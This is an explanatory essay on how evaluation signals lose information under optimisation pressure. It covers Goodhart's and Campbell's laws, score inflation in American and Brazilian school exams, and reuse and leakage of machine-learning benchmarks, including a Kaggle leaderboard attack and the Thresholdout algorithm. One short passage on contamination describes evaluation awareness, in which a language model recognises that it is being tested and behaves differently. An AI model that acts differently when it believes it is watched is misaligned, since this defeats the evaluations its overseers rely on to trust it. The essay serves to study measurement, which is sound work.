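# Whether evaluation signals lose information when they are optimised against, and what held-out human judgment can still show

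## The argument and the terms needed to test it

People often want to know something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a student understands algebra, whether a car runs clean, or whether a language model is honest. They rely instead on something they can observe, such as an exam mark, a laboratory reading or a user's rating. This observable result is the evaluation signal, and the property it is meant to reveal is the target property. Schools use the signal to admit students, regulators use it to certify cars, and AI developers use it to adjust a system until its scores go up. Any process that changes or selects a system because of its score puts optimisation pressure on the signal.

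People have long worried that such pressure ruins the signal. The best-known form of this worry comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any regular pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He was discussing monetary policy. In his recollection, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old relationships anyway, but says the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the chosen targets. He also calls the law a humorous, throwaway line. The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) point out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is a later rewording. It makes a stronger claim than the original because it omits "tend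 to".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law, as he stated it in 1976, is that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was achievement tests, which he thought were valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence but lose that value once scores become the goal of teaching. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

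### How a pass stops being evidence

A result is evidence of a property to the extent that it turns up more often with the property than without it. The likelihood ratio measures this. For a test, it is the chance of a pass among those who have the property divided by the chance among those who lack it. Multiplying the odds that someone has the property before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. For example, if half of all candidates know the material, and 90% of those who do and 10% of those who don't pass, the ratio is 9 and a candidate who passes has a 90% chance of knowing the material.

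Now attach a prize to passing. Candidates will look for whatever raises the score, and the prize is the same for learning the material as for learning the examiner's habits. If the habits are cheaper to learn, candidates who don't know the material will learn those. This is gaming: raising the score without a matching rise in the target property. Say that 80% of the ignorant now pass. The ratio drops to 1.125 and the examiner's confidence to 53%. At a ratio of exactly 1, a pass tells the examiner nothing. (A fail would still tell her something in this example, because 10% of the knowledgeable fail against 20% of the rest, so a fail halves the odds.)

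A measure can stay informative after people know about it. A swimming teacher can announce a month ahead that the exam is one length of the pool, and the exam will still work because the easiest way to swim a length is to learn to swim. A known measure can also stay informative when nobody has much reason to manipulate it. Campbell noted that people in Chicago distrusted the city's voting figures, despite elaborate precautions against fraud, but trusted its census, which had few precautions. His explanation was that jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. The argument therefore requires, besides knowledge of the measure, both pressure to improve the score and a way of passing that is easier than acquiring the property being measured.

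### Natural action and gaming ability

How much information a score loses when people game it depends on who does the gaming. Frankel and Kartik model this with agents, such as students, who each have two hidden traits. The natural action, η, is the score a student would get if nothing depended on it. Gaming ability, γ, is how easily the student can push the score above that level, through test-taking skill or paid coaching. A college then sets an award that rises by β for each extra point of score.

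A student who pushes the score up by b points gains βb and pays a cost of b²/(2mγ), where m stands for how easy the test is to manipulate. The gain per point stays constant while the cost per point grows, so the student stops where the two are equal, at b = mβγ. The college therefore observes

x = η + mβγ.

If the two traits are uncorrelated, the squared correlation between the score and the natural action (the share of the variation in scores that the natural action accounts for) is

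σ²(η) / [σ²(η) + m²β²σ²(γ)],

where σ² is the variance, the usual measure of spread. If all students have the same gaming ability, σ²(γ) is zero and the score reveals the natural action perfectly, however high the stakes and however much everyone games. In this model only differences in gaming lose information.

The stakes also affect the squared correlation, through β. With m and both variances set to 1, the squared correlation is 1 when nothing depends on the score (β = 0) and 0.50 when the award rises one for one with the score (β = 1). A college that keeps re-estimating its rule from the latest data settles at a β of about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that it would make more accurate awards if it committed to a β of about 0.59, giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. The squared correlation would then be 0.74 instead of 0.68.

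A signal that loses information about one trait can gain information about another. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), higher stakes make an agent's action reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. A college may not mind this very much if it thinks test-taking skill predicts success in later courses, but an AI developer who wants to know whether a model is honest presumably minds a great deal.

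A rewarded, fully public signal does not always lose information. In Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model, people with more of the desired trait find each additional point easier to earn, so they earn more points and the scores sort everyone correctly. Frankel and Kartik get information loss only by dropping that assumption and letting people's ability to game the signal vary separately from the trait. Making a test harder to game does not always help, either. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers find that a partial improvement can increase gaming when scores set prices such as wages, but never when they allocate a fixed number of places by rank.

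### A worked example

Real tests have measurement noise, which the model leaves out. If a score is the sum of the property, with variance 1, and noise, with variance 0.25, the squared correlation between the score and the property is 1/1.25, or 0.80. The table below gives this squared correlation and the likelihood ratio of a pass under different assumptions about what people add to their scores. For the likelihood ratio, "having the property" means being above average in it, and the pass mark is the average score, except in the second row. All quantities are normally distributed, and a point is one standard deviation of the property.

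| What people add to their scores | Squared correlation | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 5.8 |
| Two points each, old pass mark kept | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Two points each, pass mark raised by two | 0.80 | 5.8 |
| Gaming unrelated to the property, variance 1 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Gaming by the weak that closes half of every gap | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Gaming by the weak that closes every gap | 0 | 1.0 |
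| Effort worth half of each person's property | 0.90 | 8.8 |

When everyone games equally, the average shifts and the squared correlation stays at 0.80. If the examiner keeps the old pass mark, nearly everybody passes, and a pass carries almost no information. The scores still contain the information, and an examiner who knows the size of the shift can recover it by raising the pass mark. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) reaches a related result for prediction markets, where people trade on forecasts. If everyone knows for certain that a participant gains from moving the price, in many cases there are still equilibria in which participants who know different things trade differently.

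Gaming that varies independently of the property does harm that no choice of pass mark can repair. It adds a variance of 1 to the score, which lowers the squared correlation between the score and the property to 1/2.25, or 0.44. Even so, a pass still multiplies the odds that the property is present by 2.7. The argument describes a full collapse, in which a pass is as likely without the property as with it. That happens only if those who lack the property game more, and by enough to make up for what they lack.

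In the last row, the pressure makes the score more informative. If effort adds half the value of each person's property to their score, the gap between strong and weak people widens relative to the noise, and the squared correlation rises to 2.25/2.5, or 0.90. This figure is the same whether the extra points come from real learning or from polish that able people acquire more easily.

Which row describes a real test depends on how gaming is correlated with the property, which is an empirical question. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school testing, since better-off families can supply both good preparation and good coaching. They find a negative correlation plausible for sellers on a shopping site, because a seller who buys fake reviews may also skimp on product quality.

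### Level, ranking and discrimination

"The test has lost its value" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

A loss of absolute level means that a given score now indicates less of the property than it used to. In the pure case, all students game the test equally and the pass mark stays the same. The usual way to detect this loss is an audit test, a second test of the same property with no stakes attached. If scores rise by twenty points on the main test and by five on the audit test, most of the rise on the main test probably did not come from learning. Comparing averages does not show whether the best student still ranks first.

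A loss of ranking means that a worse candidate now ranks above a better one. Detecting it requires comparing the order of the same candidates on both tests. Many users of a test care only about ranking. For example, a buyer choosing between two AI models can accept inflated scores as long as the better model still scores higher.

Discrimination is how well a signal separates cases that have the property from cases that lack it, whatever the average score. It usually declines along with the accuracy of the ranking, but a ceiling on scores can reduce it while leaving the ranking intact. For example, three models that once scored 60, 70 and 80 out of 100 might now score 97, 98 and 99. Their order is the same, but if each score varies by two points from run to run, a single run can't reliably show it. Frankel and Kartik note that crowding at the top of a bounded scale loses information even when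 all agents are equally good at gaming.

### Routes of contamination

None of this can happen unless information about the evaluation reaches the process that produces the system. Any route it takes to get there is contamination, and some routes are easier to see than others.

Leaked test items are the simplest case. Campbell described a school experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. An AI developer can do the same unintentionally if the model's training text includes the test questions.

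Adaptive reuse can inflate scores even when no test questions leak. A developer tests one version, keeps whatever scored well, builds the next and tests again on the same questions. The developer sees only the scores, but selecting on them is enough to cause the problem. If a hundred versions are equally good and their scores differ only by the noise in the example above, the best score will be about 1.25 points above that version's true level, on average. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a wiki that covers AI alignment, explains that stronger selection can make this worse because a search for the highest estimate also favours large upward errors. In its example, five options are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five are worth minus $20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. The option with the highest estimate will be one of those worth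 minus $20 roughly nine times in ten.

The same article records a counterexample from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. If the score and the property follow a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, choosing the top scorer remains the best available policy, though the winner will on average have less of the property than its score suggests. In the worked example, a candidate three points above average would have an average of 2.4 points of the property without gaming, and 1.3 with independent gaming. Selection on a noisy score therefore produces a shortfall first, and becomes dangerous where the errors are much larger for some options than for others. In the ordinary case, a known bound limits how quickly a test becomes less informative through reuse.

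Familiarity with the format is harder to classify. Practice on past papers teaches a student how long to spend on each question and which wrong answers examiners tend to include. Only some of that carries over to other work, so practice can be partly learning and partly gaming the test.

A system can also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if it doesn't know the answers. It needs only some cue that a test is under way. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a language model's recognition that it is probably being tested. New questions don't prevent this if the setting looks like a test.

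### Conditions for held-out human judgment

One response to optimisation pressure is to use a held-out evaluation, which is one that nobody has used, directly or through feedback, to train, tune or select the system being judged. Human judgment is an obvious candidate, such as a teacher reading an essay, a programmer reviewing code or a panel comparing two answers. The hypothesis for the cases that follow is that held-out human judgment stays diagnostic when it meets three conditions.

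Held-out judgment should be independent, meaning that whatever inflates the score does not also mislead the judge. Agreement between the judge and the score is a poor check on this. In the earlier case where gaming has variance 1, suppose the judge's own noise is as small as the test's. If gaming does not affect her ratings, they correlate with the scores at 0.60. If it affects her ratings exactly as it affects the scores, the correlation rises to 0.89, but her ratings become no better than the test as a guide to the property. A developer who chose the judge with the higher correlation would therefore choose the less accurate one.

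A held-out human judgment should be unanticipated, meaning that the people and processes that shape the system have had no chance to prepare for this judge or this kind of question (m is close to zero in the model). It should also not be fed back, meaning that the verdict changes neither the training nor the choice of the next version (β is zero). These conditions overlap, since a surprise inspection with heavy consequences can still be uncontaminated the first time but is no longer a surprise after that. A panel whose verdict decides which version a company releases is part of the selection, even if its ratings never enter the training data.

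The three conditions do not make a judge accurate. A judge who meets them all but whose noise has a variance of 3 reaches a squared correlation of 0.25, below the 0.44 of the gamed test. Holding out a judgment protects the information it contains but adds none. The hypothesis would be in doubt if competent judges met all three conditions and still missed what a later measurement found. It would also need revision if ratings used directly in training stayed informative for years, because at least one of the conditions would then be unnecessary.

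## School exams in the United States and Brazil

Schools are a good place to study whether scores lose information, because the same pupils can sit two exams in the same subject, only one of which matters to their teachers. In the 1980s many American states and school districts began to hold schools accountable for test scores, and scores often rose in the first few years. In 1988 John Cannell reported that almost every state and most districts were describing themselves as above average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Cannell's report suggested that something was wrong with the scores, but it didn't show how much of the rise was real.

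### An old test given again

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district bought commercial multiple-choice tests and published each school's median score. It used one test until the spring of 1986 and a different one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

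The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which count years and months of schooling. A score of 3.7 is what the typical American pupil gets in the spring of third grade, and each tenth is one school month. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. The median score fell to 3.7 when the new test replaced it and was back at about 4.3 by 1990, so the published figures showed a full recovery. But on the old test, the median school in 1990 scored only 3.83, four months below the 1986 level.

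The gap between the two tests in 1990 was wider than these figures show, because the old test compared pupils with a national sample from seven years earlier, when the standard was easier. On newer norms, the old-test median was 3.7, about six months below the new-test median.

A real decline in mathematics could explain why pupils did worse on the old test than their predecessors had, but not why the same schools scored six months higher on one test than on another in the same spring. Changes in the pupil population could not explain much either. Scores on the old test did tend to fall more in schools whose minority enrolment grew (the correlation in mathematics was -0.31), but minority enrolment hardly changed on average.

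The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, including one that scored three years and three months lower. Another five did better on the old test, by about three months at most. Some of this spread comes from the new test's grade-equivalent scale, which stretches out high scores. But if any of it comes from test preparation, the inflation was uneven, and uneven gaming is what damages rankings in Frankel and Kartik's model. Koretz and colleagues had expected more inflation among low-scoring minority pupils. In this preliminary analysis, neither the share of minority pupils nor the share receiving free lunches was closely related to how far a school fell on the old test.

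The reading results were less consistent. The median school's score dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 when the district changed tests and had reached only 3.1 by 1990. On the old test it scored about 3.4 in 1990, again four months below 1986. But once the researchers put both tests on comparable norms, the median school did about equally well on each. Pupils had apparently lost ground on a test that their schools no longer prepared them for, without gaining much on its replacement. This could mean that the 1986 reading scores were somewhat inflated and the 1990 scores were inflated very little, or that reading simply declined. The data are consistent with both explanations.

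### What the parallel form missed

Pupils might have done worse on the researchers' tests only because the results had no consequences. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the current test a few weeks after the district's own testing. This form had different questions but the same content, format and difficulty. If pupils weren't trying on the researchers' tests, their scores should have dropped on this form too.

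The median pupil scored at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both forms. Other pupils in the same district took either the old test or an "alternate" test written by the researchers. The alternate test covered the same content as the current test but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. The table shows how far scores on each of these two tests fell below the same pupils' scores on the current test.

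| Test compared with the current one | Pupils | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form: new questions, same format | About 135 | 0 percentile points, 1 month | 2 points, 1 month |
| Old test, on newer norms | About 750 | 16 points, 7 months | 4 points, 0 months |
| Alternate test: same content, other formats | 620–707 | 15 points, 7 months | 7 points, 3 months |

Open-ended questions are harder for everybody, so the researchers equated the alternate test to the current test in two other districts. One had low-stakes testing, and the other had high stakes but used a different test. A pupil with no special preparation for the current test should therefore get about the same result on both tests. Equating also avoids a weakness of the old-test comparison, which relies on two publishers' national norms being equally strict.

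The parallel form was included as a control, but I think it produced the study's most useful result for test designers. Its questions were new to the pupils, and so held out in the narrow sense, but they missed nearly all of the inflation that the other two tests revealed in mathematics. Teachers had presumably drilled the topics and question types that this test favours rather than particular questions, and a parallel form shares those topics and types. Writing new questions to the same specification therefore protects against leaked answers but does very little to prevent other kinds of inflation.

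The control has limits. Weaker motivation and the loss of any memorised questions would lower scores on the parallel form, while pupils' recent practice would raise them, so a near-zero difference could result from effects that cancel out. The sample was also small, and its pupils scored above the district average. Still, poor motivation could explain the 15-point gap on the alternate test only if practice had almost exactly offset an equally large effect on the parallel form.

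### Kentucky and Chicago

In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools according to their results on a state test that relied heavily on written answers. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the gains on this test with results on two outside tests. One was the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a sample of pupils across the country and has no consequences for them or their schools. Kentucky's mathematics gains were several times as large on the state test as on the national one, and its fourth-grade reading scores rose only on the state test. The other was the ACT, a college-entry test, where scores did not rise as much as high-school scores on the state test.

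The ACT is a useful comparison because students who take it want a high score, so low effort is a poor explanation for the missing gains. But its content differs from the state's curriculum, and only some students take it. Kentucky also shows that replacing multiple-choice questions with written answers does not by itself prevent score inflation.

Chicago has better data on individual pupils. From 1996–97 its public schools required pupils in grades three, six and eight to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills before moving up. Pupils who failed went to summer school and retook the test, and in the first year about 20% of third-graders repeated the grade. The city also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms in reading, and teachers at those schools could lose their jobs.

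Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, estimated what scores would have been without the policy, using pupils' backgrounds and earlier results and the trend before 1997. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above this estimate in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. An increase of 0.30 would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 62nd percentile. A comparison with other large Midwestern cities gave slightly bigger effects of 0.35 and 0.25.

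Chicago pupils also took a state exam, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which did not affect promotion or probation. Their scores had been catching up with those of other Illinois cities for several years, and in grades three and six this trend did not change when the policy began. Eighth-graders' scores improved somewhat from 1996. After allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimated that the policy slightly lowered scores on the state exam.

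The state exam was not an entirely neutral audit test, though, because before 1995 Chicago's schools had paid more attention to it than to the Iowa test, and Illinois had used it to put weak schools on a watch list. If teachers stopped preparing for the state exam when the city changed its priorities, some old score inflation may have faded while pupils learned more. The fading inflation would offset the gains in learning, so the comparison would make the policy look worse than it was.

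Jacob compared pupils who had taken identical questions in different years, which helps to separate the possibilities. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on complex skills such as estimation and word problems. The Iowa test has a larger share of straight computation than the state exam. Teachers seem to have moved their lessons towards the skills that raise Iowa scores, so the pupils' learning was real but narrower.

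Reading scores improved about equally on all kinds of question, but more at the end of the test than at the start. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 in the last. Pupils apparently concentrated for longer once the result mattered. Guessing would explain only 10 to 15% of the gains, even if every extra answer were a guess.

Effort that depends on the stakes makes audit tests harder to interpret. A pupil who gives up halfway through an unimportant exam knows more than her score shows. When stakes make her finish, her score rises without any new learning, which would count as gaming by the definition used so far, even though the higher score is more accurate. An audit without stakes can therefore make a legitimate gain look spurious, which is why the parallel form in the 1991 study was worth including.

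### Was it just bad security?

The testing researcher Richard Phelps argues instead that lax security caused the inflated scores. Schools could see test papers in advance and reuse them, so the obvious remedy would be to lock up the papers and supervise the exams. He also objects that nobody can check the 1991 study because it doesn't name the district.

The complaint about anonymity is fair. Outsiders cannot find out how securely the district kept its test papers or what happened to schools with poor results. On the second point, Koretz and colleagues say only that people perceived the programme as high-stakes. They had a practical reason for not naming the district, because another of their main sites had withdrawn weeks before testing for fear of the political consequences of being identified. But readers still can't check these details, so on its own the study deserves less weight than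 one from a named city.

Phelps's explanation of the gains is less convincing, because the parallel form tests part of it directly. If teachers had taught the actual questions, or helped pupils during the district's exam, scores should have fallen when the researchers gave pupils a form with different questions. The explanation could still hold if teachers had also obtained the parallel form, which I can't rule out for a test sold commercially, or if practice effects hid the drop.

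Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt found that cheating in Chicago classrooms increased substantially after the policy began, but that it could explain only an extremely small part of the gains. The difference in gains between sums and word problems also suggests that cheating explains little of them, since a stolen answer key would help equally with both.

Even if Phelps were right about the cause, the published scores would still have overstated what pupils knew, though the remedy would be different. Tighter security helps with leaked questions, but it doesn't stop a teacher from legitimately noticing that the fraction questions on the test always take the same form.

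### Building the audit into the exam

Separate audit tests are expensive, and pupils may not take them seriously. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010), Koretz and the Dutch psychometrician Anton Béguin proposed avoiding both problems by placing audit items inside the ordinary exam. These items test the same knowledge as the regular questions but avoid the predictable features that coaching exploits, such as a favourite type of diagram or a standard wording. Each pupil answers only a few, and different pupils get different ones, so the items together cover much of the subject in little exam time.

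The comparison is then between trends. Suppose pupils answer 50% of both kinds of question correctly in the first year, and five years later they answer 65% of the regular questions and 55% of the audit items correctly. Two-thirds of the 15-point gain is then specific to the regular questions. It doesn't matter if the audit items are harder, because their difficulty is the same in both years. Pupils should also try equally hard on all the questions, because they can't easily tell which are which.

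The 1991 parallel form shows how an audit could fail. If the people who write the audit items follow the same habits as those who write the regular items, scores on both will rise together and the audit will find nothing. Audit items also have a limited life, because teachers who have seen enough of them can learn their style. An exam board would have to keep writing questions that test the same mathematics in ways teachers haven't anticipated, and people may disagree about which features of a question are part of the mathematics and which are incidental.

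### Brazil's ENEM

The American studies are mainly about the level of scores. Someone choosing between applicants cares more about how they rank, and in a Brazilian example, higher stakes seem to have made the ranking more accurate.

Brazil created the ENEM, a national exam at the end of secondary school, in 1998 to provide information about school performance. In 2009 the education ministry redesigned it so that universities could also use it for admissions. The country's federal universities are free, prestigious and hard to get into, and until then each had set its own entrance exam. They switched to the ENEM at different times. Universities in São Paulo state mostly switched at once. In Minas Gerais, the share of places filled through the ENEM doubled from 36% to 72% with the 2013 exam.

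About four in five federal university students attend in the state where they were born, so the same exam mattered much more to ambitious students in some states than to similar students in others. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, used this difference to separate the effect of stakes from other changes over the decade. They compared how results changed in states whose universities were adopting the exam with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

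Millions more candidates signed up for the exam once it could be used for university admission, so a simple comparison would also have reflected a change in who took it. To avoid this, the researchers studied final-year students at schools that had appeared in the government's performance reports every year from 2005 to 2015, where many students took the exam regardless. This left about 2.5 million students at 3,276 schools. The number and family backgrounds of candidates from these schools changed little when local universities adopted the ENEM.

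Before adoption, students at private schools scored 1.23 standard deviations above students at public schools, averaged across the four main subjects. When federal admissions in a state went from not using the ENEM to relying on it completely, this gap widened by 0.11, or about 9%, because private-school scores rose while public-school scores hardly changed. The gap between richer and poorer students grew by 0.09. A private-school student who would have just qualified for a federal programme of middling selectivity could, with the extra 0.11, qualify for one at the 58th percentile.

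So far this is what critics of entrance exams would predict. But Reyes and colleagues could also link scores to what happened to the students at university, and there the results went the other way:

| Outcome | Correlation with scores before adoption | Change with full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in any college by 2019 | 0.372 | +0.036 |
| Earned a degree by 2019 | 0.257 | +0.033 |
| Stayed in college for three years | 0.142 | +0.033 |
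| Completed the programme within five years | 0.071 | +0.044 |

The last two rows cover only students who enrolled in college. The correlation between scores and staying for three years rose by 23% relative to its starting value, and the correlation with finishing in five years rose by 62%. Individual students' scores were still weak predictors. Squaring the correlations shows that scores accounted for about 3% of the variation in three-year persistence, up from 2%.

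Better scores also get students into different universities, which might affect who graduates. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis among students on the same course at the same institution. Scores' correlations with staying for three years and with finishing in five still rose, by 0.043 and 0.035. Scores became no better at predicting the fraction of credits students completed. The results for wages were mixed, probably because many students were still at university or had only just left. Reyes still listed the study among his working papers in 2026.

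### Why higher stakes might help

One possible reason is family background. If money buys both exam preparation and support at university, a score that reflects money more strongly will also predict graduation better. This explains part of the result, since adjusting for private schooling, family income, parents' education and race removes 37% of the increase for three-year persistence and 60% for finishing in five years. The rest is information that a university could not have got from those characteristics.

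Much of that remaining information concerns which school a student attended. When Reyes and colleagues compared students within the same school, more than 80% of the improvement disappeared for both outcomes. The high-stakes exam seems to have improved mainly at distinguishing schools whose students finish university from schools whose students don't. An admissions office can use that, but it is a weaker result than showing that the exam better identifies the most able student in a classroom.

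Another possible reason is that preparation taught students things they needed later. The gap between private and public schools grew in all seven areas of the mathematics exam and in nearly all of its 30 more detailed skills. It grew most on skills that better predicted staying at university. The gap with public schools also widened more for private schools that specialised in exam preparation, by 0.18 standard deviations. This pattern looks different from Chicago, where gains in mathematics were largest on routine computation.

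Effort on exam day may also have mattered, though the study has no measure of it. Private-school students had more reason to concentrate because they had a realistic chance of a federal place, while most public-school students scored too far below the cut-offs for a small improvement to matter. If some able students had previously made little effort in the exam, higher stakes would have removed a source of noise, as they may have done at the end of the Chicago reading test.

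While the ENEM was low-stakes, ambitious students in Brazil were already studying hard for their local university's own entrance exam, and they redirected this work when universities adopted the ENEM. The ministry had wanted the new exam to match the school curriculum better than many of the old ones did. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from redirecting existing effort to a broader test, and a country that had no entrance exams before might get a different result from introducing them.

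The Brazilian and American findings are compatible, because inflated scores can still rank people better if stronger students gain more from preparation. Reyes and colleagues gave no audit test, so their study cannot show how much of the private schools' gain would have appeared on a different exam. The 1991 study did not follow its third-graders to see whether their scores predicted later success. The pressure fell mainly on schools in Kentucky and on both pupils and schools in Chicago, whereas students in Brazil were competing for something they wanted themselves.

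### When to announce the questions

The American economist Edward Lazear showed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that, even when breadth of preparation matters, whether an examiner should keep a test's contents secret depends on how hard it is for students to learn. In his model, an exam works like a speed trap. Police with too few officers to watch every road can announce where they will be, so that drivers slow down only there, or they can keep the locations secret. Secrecy works only if the chance of being caught is high enough to worry drivers.

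Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the exam has room for 20. Knowing a topic that comes up is worth 10 to a student. On the same scale, the effort of learning a topic is 1 for a quick learner and 5 for a slow learner. If the teacher announces the 20 topics, learning each one brings a certain reward of 10, so both kinds of student learn those 20 and ignore the other 80. If the teacher keeps the topics secret, each has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so the expected reward for learning it is 2. That exceeds the effort for quick learners, who study all 100 topics, but not for slow learners, who study none.

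The better policy depends on how many students are quick learners. If the questions are kept secret, students learn an average of 50 topics each when half the class are quick learners, but only 10 when a tenth are. If the questions are announced, the average is 20 in both cases. The two policies give the same average when a fifth of the class are quick learners. Announcing the questions therefore makes sense for students who find learning hard and would otherwise give up.

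Announcing the questions does make the scores less informative. Every student in the example now scores 20 out of 20, as would someone who had already known the whole syllabus. With secret questions, the quick learners score 20 and the slow learners score 0, so the examiner can tell exactly who knows the syllabus. A test that uses the same format and favours the same topics every year gradually becomes like a test with announced questions, even if nobody decides to announce them. That seems to be what happened in the unnamed district.

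Higher stakes can change how much students learn. If the teacher keeps the questions secret but makes each tested topic worth 30 instead of 10, the expected reward for learning a topic rises to 6. That outweighs the effort even for a slow learner, so everyone studies all 100 topics. If students can work out which 20 will come up, they still learn only those 20, despite the higher reward.

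## Machine-learning benchmarks that were reused or leaked

Machine-learning researchers guard against inflated scores by splitting their examples at random, training a model on one part and measuring its accuracy on the other, called the test set or holdout set. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on the test set. Adaptive reuse, in which researchers repeatedly adjust their models in response to test scores, weakens this defence. Many teams often share one public test set, known as a benchmark, and may reuse it this way for years.

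When developers reuse a benchmark, they learn about the test only through their scores. Large language models can be exposed to the test more directly, because developers train them on much of the internet, where the questions themselves may appear.

### How much can leak through a score

Suppose a researcher has 1,024 models that would each get exactly half of all possible questions right, and she tests them on 10,000 questions. Luck in the choice of questions will typically move a model's score by half a percentage point. If she decides in advance which model to report, its score will be correct on average, but if she reports the highest score, it will be about 1.6 points too high, provided the models' errors are unrelated.

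Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, connect this bias to the amount of information that the researcher's choice carries about the luck in the scores. A choice made in advance carries none, so it produces no bias. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result from a list of candidates to any learning algorithm. Their theorem concerns training data, but it applies just as well to a test set that influences which model a developer chooses. For scores between 0 and 1,

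expected gap ≤ √(I / 2n).

The gap is the difference between the chosen model's score on the test and its true average score, and n is the number of test questions. I is the mutual information between the test set and the chosen model, which is how much someone could learn about the test set from knowing the model. It is measured in nats. One bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, is about 0.693 nats.

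| How a developer uses a test of 10,000 questions | Information | Limit on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reports one model chosen in advance | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Picks at random from the top 32 of 1,024 equally good models | 5 bits | 1.3 points |
| Picks the best of 1,024 models | 10 bits | 1.9 points |
| Builds a model from the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no queries | Up to 1,000 bits | 18.6 points |
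| Trains on the answers to all the questions, each with four options | About 20,000 bits | 83 points |

The last figure does not limit anything, because a model that goes from guessing to knowing every answer gains only 75 points. The formula is nearly exact, however, for picking the best of many equally good models. The true gap in the example is 1.6 points against a limit of 1.9, and Russo and Zou show that the two converge as the number of candidates grows. If one model is clearly better than the others, luck has less influence on the choice and the bias is smaller.

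The formula limits the average gap over many possible test sets, so the gap on any one of them can exceed that limit. It also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions that matter. If users ask different kinds of questions, the formula cannot be used to predict how well the model will do.

A developer who only picks the best of a list uses up very few bits, but one who combines the results of many queries can use up far more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind on prediction contests hosted by the company Kaggle. Competitors submit answers for a set of examples whose correct labels are secret. Kaggle scores part of the set immediately for a public leaderboard and keeps the rest for a private, final ranking.

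The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers many times and keeps the submissions that score at least 50%. For each example, she takes a majority vote of the kept submissions. Each agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. With 4,000 publicly scored examples and 1,000 random submissions, the vote should get about 61% of those examples right, while the best single submission would get under 53%. On the private examples, the vote is still right half the time, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject of the contest.

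### The reusable holdout

Researchers can do much the same thing by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, then kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set. The 500 strongest attributes then voted on each label.

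Checking every attribute on the holdout set inflated the classifier's score there, even though the practice looks careful because she had not trained on that data. The finished classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, averaged over 100 runs. By the formula above, a gap of 13 points on 10,000 examples requires at least 490 bits of information, which she had picked up while checking the attributes. Its training score was also over 63%, so she would have seen two wrong scores that agreed.

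Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst use a holdout set many times. She can do whatever she likes with the training set, but she can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. The analyst sends a query, such as the share of examples that a model classifies correctly.
2. Thresholdout calculates the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
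3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points plus a little random noise, Thresholdout returns the training-set answer.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst whose results hold up on the holdout set learns only that they hold up. She learns more about the set when she has overfitted, and the budget limits how often that can happen. Because of the noise, swapping one holdout example for another barely changes the probability of any reply, so she can't tailor a model to particular examples. Computer scientists call this property differential privacy and first developed it to protect people whose records are in a database.

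In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. But if an analyst expects to overfit no more than ten times and wants a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that 1,000 answers are all within five points of the truth, the constants in the proof require about 70 million holdout examples.

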